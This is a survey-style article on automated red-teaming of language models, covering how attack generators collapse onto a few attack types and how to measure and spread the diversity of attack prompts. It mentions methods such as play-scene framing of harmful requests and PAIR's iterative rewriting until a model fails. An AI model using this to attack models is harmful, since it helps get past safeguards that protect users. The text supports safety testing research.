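# Spreading automated red-teaming prompts across a language model's different failures

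## Failure regions and why attack prompts cluster

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before someone hostile does. With a language model, the tester usually writes a prompt and checks whether the reply insults someone, leaks private data or does something else the developer wanted to prevent. At first people wrote these prompts by hand, which is slow and covers only what the writers happen to think of. Automated red teaming uses a program to write the prompts, and usually to judge the replies as well. A program can try hundreds of thousands of prompts, but left alone it tends to find the same fault repeatedly with slightly different wording.

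*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, started the practice of using one language model to red-team another. They used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, both to run the target chatbot and to write questions for it. They prompted Gopher with the harmless opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and sampled half a million questions. A smaller model, which they had trained to recognise offensive text, flagged 3.7 per cent of the chatbot's replies, giving 18,444 failing questions.

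### The testing loop

Most later systems keep the same parts. The target model is the model under test, and a probe is one test prompt. Probes come either from an attack generator, which is a language model that writes them, or from a pool of prompts the tester collected in advance. The target model replies to a probe x, and a judge (a classifier, another language model, sometimes a person) gives the reply a score f(x) for how bad it is. The program then picks more probes, with or without using the scores so far, until it has used up its query budget, the limit on how many probes it can send. It often sends probes in batches, which are sets of probes chosen together before any of them is scored.

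A probe x counts as a failure of the target model when its score f(x) is above some threshold. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses scores from −1 to 1 and treats anything above 0 as a failure. The tester sees only the model's replies and their scores. The paper's pools held between 63,000 and a million candidate messages, and one experiment had a budget of 20,000 queries. Nearly all of the largest pool therefore had to go untested, so the choice of probes mattered a great deal.

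The tester chooses both the threshold and the judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge from the standard it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks company policy. The judge often matches that standard poorly. A count of failures therefore always depends on the judge and threshold used.

### What makes two failures neighbours

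If a model complies with a harmful request written as a scene from a play, it will probably comply again when the characters have other names. A single failing prompt is therefore rarely of much interest, and a developer would like to treat all the variants as one fault. A failure region is a set of prompts, close together under a stated measure of distance, on which the target model fails. Whether real failures form such regions has to be tested by experiment.

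Programs mostly measure the distance between texts with embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Using one popular OpenAI embedding model, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to unrelated prompts typically scored about 0.11, while answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas scored about 0.7. So two texts can score 0.7 merely because they answer the same question.

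"Nearby" also depends on what goes into the embedding. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PROBELLM* that embeddings of the prompt alone tend to group failures by subject. Two algebra problems end up close together even if the model misread one and made an arithmetic mistake in the other. Their system therefore has a language model describe the error and embeds that description together with the prompt, so that distance reflects how the model failed as well as what the prompt was about. The same failures can form different regions under the two distances, so a count of a model's failure regions is meaningful only for a chosen distance.

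### Near-copies at the top of one ranking

Suppose a program ranks all the untested prompts by how promising they look and sends the top 20 as a batch. If one prompt ranks high, its paraphrases rank high for the same reason, and they fill the batch. Each prompt is a sensible choice on its own, but after the first result, the other 19 add little information. The program collects results to update its ranking, yet picking the whole batch from the top of the list at once amounts to assuming that the results will not change the ranking, as *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) points out.

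*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) showed how near-duplicates can harm active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label next. The researchers tripled a standard collection of handwritten digits by copying every image twice, then added a little noise so that the copies differed slightly. A common method that picked the ten highest-scoring images at a time did worse than choosing at random. It scored a batch by adding up how informative each image was on its own, so it counted three copies of one informative image three times. Scoring the ten images jointly, with shared information counted once, fixed the problem. The same problem can occur in any pool that contains near-duplicates, and a pool of prompts written by a language model is likely to contain many.

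### Generators that repeat what works

Perez and colleagues also trained their attack generator by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn more reward. The reward was higher when the judge rated the chatbot's reply as more likely to be offensive. To keep the generator from settling on a single successful question, they added a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with. With the penalty at its weakest, more than 40 per cent of the questions drew an offensive reply, over ten times the original rate, but 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible". The generator mostly asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, because such questions tended to draw offensive replies.

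This is mode collapse, the tendency of a trained generator to produce variants of a few outputs. It persisted with newer models. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examined two later attack generators working against OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that one wrote mostly about hackers, while the other wrote mostly about assassins even though it was explicitly rewarded for varied wording.

It is tempting to blame bad luck or a clumsy training algorithm. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the usual training objective asks for this outcome. Let q(x) be the probability that the starting model writes probe x, r(x) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty for drifting. The generator that best satisfies the objective writes x with probability

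p(x) ∝ q(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

and so, for any two probes a and b,

p(a)/p(b) = q(a)/q(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

If the starting model writes two attacks equally often and their rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, the better one becomes 2.7 times as common as the other at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it becomes about 22,000 times as common, so the other almost disappears although it works nearly as well. When the rewards are equal, the exponential term is 1, so an attack that starts 50 times rarer than another stays 50 times rarer at any β. Better optimisation only brings the model closer to these uneven frequencies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also traces collapse to maximising average reward, and finds that too little exploration does not fully explain it.

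### The habits of language models

Language models repeat themselves, so a generator does so even without any training in attack. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and computed the effective number of different answers among the 16. That number was about 3.4 for the raw model and about 1.8 after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. On story-writing prompts, the measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in one version of the model, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen probes from such a model could therefore be worded quite differently and still amount to only two distinct attacks.

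Olmo lost the most variety, 62 per cent, when its developers trained it to imitate worked answers from just two other models. Reinforcement learning was not the main cause, since the versions that went straight to it from the base model kept 93 per cent of the original variety on average.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that adding a second generator from a different company would not help much. The study put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Schaeffer and colleagues object that these figures are striking only when compared with answers to unrelated prompts, since 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers to the same prompt exceed 0.8 even when their ideas differ. The objection considerably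 weakens the cross-model evidence, because the lowest cross-model averages are about what answers with different ideas would score. The effect remains, though, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) adds a human comparison, in which model answers cluster tightly while human answers to the same prompts spread thinly over the same area, though the picture is a two-dimensional projection that combines 30 prompts.

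Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The answers also included 36 other comparisons, 23 of which appeared in fewer than seven answers each, so the models can produce alternatives but seldom do. Changing the prompt reliably raised the measured variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time alone cannot fix the lack of variety, but their main test of this was to switch off the model's written reasoning, which is different from asking for variety. None of these experiments used attack prompts, so applying their results to attacks is an inference, though a modest one.

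### What the attack success rate leaves out

Red-teaming papers usually report the attack success rate, the share of probes that make the target model fail. Suppose a target has five failure regions and a tester sends 40 probes, of which 20 succeed, giving an attack success rate of 50 per cent. Suppose also that each successful probe independently lands in one of the five regions, with probabilities of 90, 5, 3, 1 and 1 per cent. The chance that at least one of the 20 successes lands in a region with probability p is 1 − (1 − p)^20, and the expected number of regions found is the sum of these chances over the five regions.

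| Share of successful probes | Chance that 20 successes reach the region |
|---|---|
| 90% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 3% | 46% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 1% | 18% |
| Expected number of regions found | about 2.5 of 5 |

With equal shares of 20 per cent, each region has a 99 per cent chance of being hit at least once, and the expected number of regions hit is about 4.9. The attack success rate is still 50 per cent, but coverage changes. Coverage is the share of known regions hit by at least one probe.

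Perez and colleagues saw that a biased generator would neglect some kinds of question, so they sampled hundreds of thousands. Larger samples do reach more regions, but slowly. In the uneven case, 100 successes find 4.2 regions on average, still fewer than 20 evenly spread successes find. A 95 per cent chance of reaching a particular region with a 1 per cent share requires 299 successes. Huang and colleagues suggest scoring runs so that each kind of failure earns credit only up to a cap. With a cap of three, a run that puts 18 successes in one region and one in each of two others scores 5, while a run that puts four in each of the five regions scores 15.

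Averages can mislead in this way on real models too. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. The average success rate stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, but the distribution of success across prompts changed a lot.

### Who wants the spread

Developers want attack prompts that expose different failures because they repair underlying faults rather than individual prompts. Perez and colleagues used embeddings to sort their roughly 18,000 failing questions into 100 clusters and found, among other things, that the chatbot went along with questions whose premise it should have rejected. One possible remedy was to add training examples in which a speaker rejects a premise. The researchers also traced one offensive joke to the training data, where it occurred 546 times and a developer could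 delete it. If all the questions had been about invisibility, they would have supported roughly one such repair.

When probes are clustered, finding no failures is weaker evidence that none exist than the number of probes suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction, which is to divide the number of probes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of similar probes and ρ is the correlation of results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 probes carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

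After finding some failures, an evaluator needs to know how many kinds remain, a problem biologists also face with species. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts their insight that things seen once are evidence about things not yet seen, and warns that a slowing rate of discovery does not mean there is nothing left. The Good–Turing estimate uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. In the uneven example, this averages about 5 per cent after 20 successes. That is correct, but half of the regions are typically still missing, because many rare kinds of failure can together have only a small chance of appearing next. Under the error bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the margin at 95 per cent confidence is wider than the whole range from 0 to 1 for 20 observations, and about 11 percentage points for 2,000.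 The bound also assumes independent draws from one fixed source, and a program's draws are no longer independent once it steers away from what it has already found.

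## Telling whether two attacks are different

To count failure regions, or the share of them that a batch has reached, a tester needs a rule for deciding when two successful probes are the same attack. Red-teaming papers use several such rules, which disagree even on very simple texts. Take three harmless prompts of ten words each:

- A: How do I fix a flat tyre on my bike?
- B: What is the easiest way to mend a bicycle puncture?
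- C: How do I fix a flat note on my flute?

A and B ask for the same thing in different words. C reuses most of A's words to ask about music.

### Shared words

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, introduced Self-BLEU as a sign of mode collapse in text generators, and red-teaming papers later adopted it. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEU takes every run of n consecutive words in a text and finds the share, pₙ, that also occurs in at least one reference text. For runs of one and two words, and texts of equal length,

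BLEU = √(p₁ · p₂).

A shares eight of its ten words with C, and six of its nine word pairs, so the two score √(0.8 × 0.667) = 0.73. A and B have only the word "a" in common and no word pair, so they score 0. Self-BLEU compares each text t in a set V with all the others and takes the average:

Self-BLEU(V) = (1/|V|) · Σ BLEU(t, V without t).

Self-BLEU for the three prompts is (0.73 + 0 + 0.73)/3 = 0.49. A lower value means more variety, so many papers report 1 − Self-BLEU. A tester who has A and uses this measure to choose a different prompt would add the paraphrase B rather than C.

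*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) tested this weakness. Crowd workers wrote sets of texts with varied wording, but only some of the sets also varied in content. Measures based on word overlap gave both kinds of set nearly the highest possible score. Sentence embeddings separated them better, though human raters did best. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also found that measures of content beat measures of wording, on three datasets. Word overlap is still popular. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) used Self-BLEU on single words as its main measure of variety, to stay consistent with earlier red-teaming work. Self-BLEU takes little compute and detects when a generator repeats itself nearly word for word.

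### Distance in meaning

The usual alternative is the mean pairwise cosine distance. If eᵢ is the embedding of probe i, then for n probes

D = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j.

The cosines in this table are invented, but a model trained on meaning should put the pairs in roughly this order.

| Pair | Word overlap (BLEU) | Cosine similarity (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
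| A and B: same request | 0 | 0.8 |
| A and C: similar wording | 0.73 | 0.4 |
| B and C: neither | 0 | 0.3 |

The closest pair is now A and B, and the mean distance is 0.5.

A set of attacks can also score well on diversity because they pursue different goals. *PLAGUE* (2025) therefore averages only over successful attacks with the same harmful goal, so the score reflects different ways of reaching it. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, applies the same restriction and divides a trained generator's spread by its spread before training.

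Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics were. They then checked whether 21 embedding-based measures ranked the collections correctly. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated points, but on real sentences its average correlation with the correct ranking fell to about half. The best measure, Graph Entropy, reached 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77.

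The test used encyclopedia sentences rather than attacks, and the result for mean distance also varied with the embedding model. Mean distance detected extra topics poorly with one model and reasonably well with another. An embedding model built to capture writing style could not detect differences in topic with any measure the researchers applied.

### Categories and clusters

A tester can also use a classifier to sort successful probes into a fixed list of hazards, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm, and count the categories hit. This count is easy to explain to a developer, but it ignores all differences within a category and any hazard missing from the list. It also ignores how evenly the successes are spread. If 100 successes fall into five categories as 90, 5, 3, 1 and 1, the count is five, the same as if each category had 20.

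The effective number of categories corrects for this. It is exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy and pᵢ is the share of successes in category i. This is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy. It is 1.6 for the uneven split and 5 for an even split across five categories.

Clustering does not require a list of hazards. A program groups the embeddings, and the tester counts the groups. Some clustering programs require the tester to choose the number of groups in advance, as when Perez and colleagues asked for 100, so the count doesn't measure variety. Others, such as HDBSCAN, find dense groups without being given a number and leave stray points unassigned as noise. Their count still depends on settings for how large and how dense a group must be.

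### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extended the effective number to items without categories. The calculation starts with an n × n table K of similarities between probes, with 1 for each probe compared with itself. The table K/n has n eigenvalues λᵢ, which are non-negative and add up to 1. If the probes fall into a few groups of near-copies, a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are close to zero. The score is

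VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The score equals n when no two of the n probes have anything in common, and 1 when all are identical. If probes in the same category have similarity 1 and all others 0, the nonzero eigenvalues are each category's share of the probes, and the score is the effective number of categories.

The Vendi score detects duplicates better than mean distance does. Suppose 20 probes consist of ten different attacks, each sent twice. Only 10 of the 190 pairs are copies, so the mean distance is 0.95. A second set of 20 different probes, where every pair has a similarity of 0.053, has the same mean distance. The Vendi score is 10 for the first set and 19.6 for the second. Friedman and Dieng found a real case among programs that generate molecules. One program ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score, because it produced clusters of identical or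 nearly identical molecules.

The Vendi score can also distinguish between sets with the same number of categories. Two image generators each produced all 1,000 classes of a test collection, but their images scored 747 and 867, compared with 944 for the original images.

The score's unit is a completely dissimilar item, so the score can be lower than the number of attacks a person would count. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different ideas in answer to one prompt typically had a similarity of 0.7. Twenty probes that all had that similarity to one another would score only 4.2, although a person might count 20 ideas. The choice of similarity measure matters too. Prompts A, B and C score 2.2 with the illustrative cosines and 2.5 with word overlap. These totals are close, but one measure treats A and B as near-copies, while the other treats A and C that way.

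Random noise also scores as highly diverse, so Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing the diversity score with a measure of quality. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design* (Nguyen and Dieng, 2024) multiplies the diversity score by the items' average quality. In red teaming, the judge's score could serve as the quality measure, so harmless nonsense would get a low weighted score.

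### From failure cases to failure modes

None of these measures shows what a group of failures has in common. Huang and colleagues distinguish a failure case, which is a single question the target model gets wrong, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern of failures with a shared cause. For example, one wrong count of the days between two dates is a failure case. If the model repeatedly got such counts wrong because it didn't account for leap years, that would be a failure mode. A failure region may contain more than one failure mode.

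Their system, ProbeLLM, looks for wrong answers rather than harmful ones because it needs questions with answers it can check. It starts from benchmark questions that the target got wrong and grows two trees of new questions from them. In the Macro tree, a language model receives representative questions from the search so far and writes one on a different topic. In the Micro tree, the language model makes small changes to an existing question, such as swapping a name. It can search the web and run Python code to establish the right answer.

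At each step the program chooses a tree and then follows its branches to a question to build on. Let N(v) be the number of new questions already grown from question v, E(v) the number of those that the target failed, and u the parent of v. The program follows the branch with the highest value of

E(v)/N(v) + β · √(ln N(u)/N(v)).

The first term raises the score of questions that have led to failures, and the second raises the score of questions the program has seldom tried. If β = 1 and the parent has 12 attempts, a branch with five failures in ten attempts scores 1.00 and a branch with none in two attempts scores 1.11, so the program goes back to the second branch.

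After the search, HDBSCAN groups the failures using the embeddings of question and error together. For each larger group, a language model receives a few failures from the centre, plus failures from the edge paired with the most similar questions that the target answered correctly. It uses these to write a description of the failure mode. The pairs show where the weakness stops, which keeps the description from becoming too broad.

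Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, with 100 search steps on each of five benchmarks. Between 31 and 90 per cent of the generated questions produced wrong answers, depending on the model and benchmark. For four of the models, they also compared the clusters with clusters of the models' failures on existing benchmarks.

| Target model | Clusters from benchmarks (average size) | Clusters from ProbeLLM (average size) |
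|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 (30.3) | 10 (10.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (60.3) | 19 (12.6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (114.0) | 11 (13.6) |
| Ministral 14B | 6 (25.0) | 18 (10.6) |

The search itself may explain part of the difference, because the Micro tree is designed to generate close variants of one question, and a program that looks for dense groups is likely to find one among them. Having more failures to sort does not explain the difference. For Llama, both sources had about 240 failures in clusters, and for Claude, ProbeLLM found more clusters among fewer failures.

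Huang and colleagues also ran PAIR, which keeps rewriting an attack until it works, on Llama. PAIR eventually succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of its runs. Only 35 to 46 per cent of its questions drew wrong answers, though, compared with 71 to 90 per cent for ProbeLLM. HDBSCAN did not assign 77 per cent of PAIR's cases to any cluster, compared with 37 per cent of ProbeLLM's. Huang and colleagues treat unassigned cases as noise, but some may be rare failures that a tester would want to keep.

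Human reviewers agreed with the automatic marking in every case they checked, and judged about 94 per cent of the reference answers correct. The clusters were less consistent when the researchers repeated the grouping with different settings. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so, on average, in 55 to 82 per cent of the settings, depending on the target model. Huang and colleagues call this stable, but at the lower end a typical pair is separated in almost half of the settings, so small differences in the number of modes mean little.

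### Sets of different sizes

Self-BLEU tends to rise as a set of prompts grows, even if the generator has not changed, because a run of words counts as shared if any other prompt in the set contains it. A method that finds more failures therefore looks more repetitive. If a word pair has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any one prompt, the chance that at least one other prompt contains it is 39 per cent in a set of 50 and 99 per cent in a set of 500. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) noted that the original Self-BLEU paper left the number of sentences unclear, and settled on 1,000.

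Lee and colleagues solve this by comparing subsets of equal size:

Self-BLEU⁽ᵏ⁾(V) = the average of Self-BLEU(W) over all subsets W of V with k members.

There are far too many subsets to try all of them, so they average over 100 random ones. This average measures how varied k typical successes are, but not how many successes were found. Ding and colleagues try to measure both variety and number by adding up a diversity score for each successful probe and dividing by the number of probes sent.

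Counts of categories and clusters tend to rise with the number of failures, because each added failure may belong to a new group. The Vendi score can never exceed the number of items, so larger sets can score higher. Graph Entropy, which performed best overall in the tests by Su and colleagues, also grows with the size of the set, but this did not affect those tests because every collection had 10,000 sentences. Mean pairwise distance does not tend to rise as the set grows.

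ProbeLLM found a correlation of 0.86 between the number of clusters and the error rate across its 12 models, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that weaker models fail in more varied ways. But with a fixed number of search steps, a higher error rate also means more failures to cluster. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average error rate of 75 per cent and 16 clusters, while GPT-5.2 had an average error rate of 29 per cent and 5 clusters. The smaller number of failures could account for much of the difference in clusters.

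### When the measure becomes the reward

Some researchers build these measures into the training of attack generators. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) penalises a new attack for its Self-BLEU and cosine similarity to earlier successful ones. The generator can then earn reward by making edits unrelated to the attack. Two copies of prompt A have a word overlap of 1. If the generator adds ten unrelated words to each copy, with none in common, the overlap falls to 0.49 but the request stays the same. Unrelated text can also change a prompt's embedding.

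Rewarding a generator for varied words and sentence embeddings can fail to make its topics more varied, as figures from Ding and colleagues show. CALM, which had this reward but wrote mostly about assassins, had a word diversity of 20.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 14.6 for the older generator that wrote about hackers. But its topic diversity was only 1.1, compared with 2.1 for the older generator.

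Ding and colleagues' own system, RedTopic, is also rewarded for topic diversity and scores 13.9. Because training directly raised that score, the spread of RedTopic's successes over 12 hazard categories is a more independent test. The entropy of that spread was 21 per cent higher than for comparable generators. They also had to add a reward for readable text to keep the generator from producing gibberish. A standard training algorithm then optimized mainly for readability, which was easier to earn, and gave too little weight to the combined reward for harm and variety.

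### Topic, wording and strategy

Attacks can differ in topic (the harm they aim at), wording, and strategy (how they get the target to fail). A method can produce attacks that vary a lot in one of these respects and little in another. For example, a tester who puts 12 hazards into the same scene from a play has covered 12 topics with only one strategy.

Ding and colleagues separated topic from phrasing by scoring ready-made sets of attack prompts. Some sets put many topics into one template, and others used many templates for one topic. Their topic measure compares each prompt and reply with its nearest neighbours, using embeddings from Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful content.

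| Set of prompts | Word diversity | Sentence diversity | Topic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics | 1.1–3.7 | 21–27 | 10.9–15.2 |
| Many templates, one topic | 2.7–8.6 | 26–50 | 2.6–5.3 |

Sentence embeddings, which should reflect meaning, mostly gave higher scores to the sets about a single topic. The topic measure ranked the sets correctly only when it used a suitable model. With DuoGuard, another safety classifier, the single-topic sets scored 9.9 to 16.6 and the many-topic sets 11.2 to 14.7, so the scores did not separate the two kinds of set.

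Strategy needs to be measured separately because varied embeddings do not guarantee varied styles of attack, as *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compared an attack generator that trained against a learning defender with one that trained alone. Both rewrote the same starting prompts, which largely held the topic fixed. GPT-4o labelled about 250 of the attacks, each with its most prominent tactic from a list of 35. The effective number of tactics was 4.6 for the generator trained against a learning defender and 1.9 for the one trained alone. These labels depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and giving each attack a single tactic hides combinations. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) separately records each attack's harmful goal, strategy label,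 first four words and embedding.

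## Spreading a batch by distance alone

A tester who can measure the distance between two prompts can build a batch by picking prompts that are far apart, without predicting which ones will make the model fail. Software engineers developed this method for ordinary programs in the early 2000s under the name adaptive random testing, and have argued ever since about how much it helps.

### Clustered failures in ordinary programs

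Random testing runs a program on random inputs and checks the outputs. It doesn't take into account where failing inputs lie, although they often cluster. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) reviews several studies that found this clustering. In one study of control functions for nuclear reactors, virtually every fault made the program fail throughout a connected area of inputs.

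An earlier paper also called *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) gives a small example. A program takes two numbers, x and y, between 0 and 10. It should check whether x + y > 4, but the programmer typed 3 instead of 4. The program goes wrong whenever the sum is above 3 and no more than 4, a diagonal strip covering 3.5 per cent of the possible inputs. A test at (2.2, 2.2) misses the strip. Testing (2.1, 2.1) next is nearly a waste, because a point so close to a passing test will probably pass too.

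Besides strips, testers describe block patterns, where the failing inputs form a compact area, and point patterns, where they are scattered. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the point pattern with a program that subtracts instead of adding whenever both inputs are multiples of 4. Every failing input is surrounded by inputs that work, so a passing test is no evidence about the inputs near it, and keeping tests apart doesn't help find failures. Early studies suggested that blocks and strips are more common than points, but they mostly looked at numerical programs.

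The best-known version of adaptive random testing works as follows:

1. Run one test chosen at random.
2. Draw k candidates at random.
3. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest test already run.
4. Run the candidate for which that distance is largest, discard the others, and go back to step 2.

If C is the set of candidates and T the set of tests already run, the next test is the c in C with the largest value of

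min d(c, t), taken over all t in T.

Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, the earlier tests were 0.2 and 0.7, and the candidates are 0.25, 0.4 and 0.95. Their distances to the nearest earlier test are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.25, so the program runs 0.95. Inputs near an edge have an advantage because they have neighbours on only one side. As a result, the first tests gather near the edges and the method does poorly when failures are common, as Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2015) note in *A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing*.

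The 2004 experiments used 12 published numerical programs with planted errors, which failed on between 0.03 and 0.18 per cent of inputs. With ten candidates per step, the method needed fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure in every program. It needed between 34 and 52 per cent fewer tests for nine of the programs, but under 2 per cent fewer for two others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Using more than ten candidates made little difference.

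### At best, half as many tests

Many variants of adaptive random testing followed, but none cut the number of tests needed by much more than 50 per cent. Chen and Merkel showed why in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008). They considered a tester who knows the exact size, shape and orientation of the failure region, but not its location. Such a tester has far more information than adaptive random testing uses.

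Suppose the region covers a share θ of the inputs, and let N = 1/θ. Random testing needs N tests on average to hit it. Since the region could be anywhere, each test has a chance of at most θ of landing in it, and n tests together have a chance of at most nθ. The average number of tests up to the first failure is therefore at least

1 + (1 − θ) + (1 − 2θ) + … + θ = (N + 1)/2.

A regular grid of tests, spaced to fit the region, achieves this minimum. If one input in 1,000 fails, random testing needs 1,000 tests on average and the grid needs about 500. No method can reduce the number by more than half without information about where failures are likely to be. This limit also holds for several regions. The 2004 experiments found a saving of 52 per cent, but the excess over half is within their margin of error.

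The bound concerns the first failure, though, while a red-teamer wants to reach many failure regions. Suppose there are five separate regions, each covering one input in 1,000, and the grid fits all of them. The averages are then:

| | Random testing | Ideal grid |
|---|---|---|
| Tests until the first failure | 200 | 167 |
| Tests until all five regions are hit | about 2,280 | 834 |

Spreading the tests barely speeds up finding the first failure, but it makes full coverage 2.7 times as fast. Most studies of adaptive random testing counted only the tests up to the first failure, so they may understate its value for coverage. However, the grid is an ideal, and nobody knows how to build one for prompts.

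### An illusion of effectiveness?

In *Adaptive random testing: an illusion of effectiveness?*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) objected that fewer tests need not mean less work. They created 3,727 faulty programs by making small automatic changes to working ones, and ran nearly ten trillion tests. One faulty version of a program that classifies triangles by their side lengths failed on about one input in 66,000. Random testing found the fault in 10.3 milliseconds on average, while adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes, although the number of tests did not differ significantly.

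Computing distances took nearly all of the 47.7 minutes. Choosing n tests, each from k candidates, takes about kn²/2 distance computations, so the work grows with the square of the number of tests. Even if the method halved the number of tests here, from 66,000 to 33,000, it would need about 5.5 billion distance computations to save 33,000 runs. This would save time overall only if one run took more than 165,000 times as long as one distance computation.

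Bertrand Meyer, whose group had extended the method to object-oriented programs, accepted part of this. In *Testing insights* (Meyer, 2011) he agreed that what matters is the number of faults found in a given time. His group's version had needed fewer tests than random testing but had taken 1.6 times as long. But he rejected conclusions drawn from artificial faults, because automatic changes mostly resemble typing errors, such as a minus for a plus, while the interesting faults come from a programmer's mistaken reasoning. This objection also applies to much of the evidence in favour of the method, including the 12 programs of 2004. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) counted more than 55 studies with artificial faults up to the end of 2017, and only 12 that found real ones.

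Other researchers reduced the computation required. *KDFC-ART* (Mao, Zhan and colleagues) stores earlier tests in a tree that divides up the input space, so that finding a candidate's nearest neighbour takes fewer comparisons. *VPP-ART* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) builds its tree by picking one test as a vantage point and grouping the others by their distance from it. The triangle inequality often shows that a group cannot contain the nearest neighbour, so the search can skip that group. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) uses hashing that tends to put nearby inputs in the same bucket, and compares each candidate only with the tests in its own buckets. This may miss the true nearest neighbour, but it is fast even when inputs have many dimensions.

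*Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2024) replaces pairwise distances with a running count of short character sequences in the tests so far. The program picks the candidate that would make those counts most even, as measured by entropy, so the work grows in proportion to the number of tests. Under Arcuri and Briand's assumptions, the method is worthwhile if one run takes at least ten times as long as one entropy calculation. On six web applications, it covered about four times as many unique targets as random testing.

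With language models, the computation is hardly a problem even without these improvements. With the budget of 20,000 queries from one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and ten candidates per query, each choice takes 100,000 distance computations on average. For embeddings of 768 numbers, that is about 77 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second, while a large model often takes seconds to reply.

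Arcuri and Briand also found that in small sets of 15 to 50 tests, where computing distances takes almost no time, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure. This finding matters more here because a batch of probes is often about that size. The survey by Huang, Sun and colleagues lists conditions that favour the method, including a low failure rate, few failure regions and inputs with few dimensions. Prompts seem to meet none of these. The chatbot that Perez and colleagues tested failed on 3.7 per cent of questions, about 20 times the highest rate in the 2004 experiments. Most simulations of adaptive random testing used inputs of four dimensions or fewer, while prompt embeddings have hundreds.

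### Farthest-point selection from a pool of prompts

Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, tried the method on language models. They used 46 prompt templates, each a fixed instruction with a gap for varying input, with a pool of up to 1,000 inputs per template. The program repeatedly drew candidate inputs from the pool and ran the one farthest from those already used. A failure was a wrong answer from GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, OpenAI models from 2024, on tasks such as logic puzzles and sorting news articles. None of the tasks involved harmful replies.

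They compared several distances. One uses a file-compression program and no language model at all. If C(x) is the length of text x after compression, and xy is the two texts joined together, then

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

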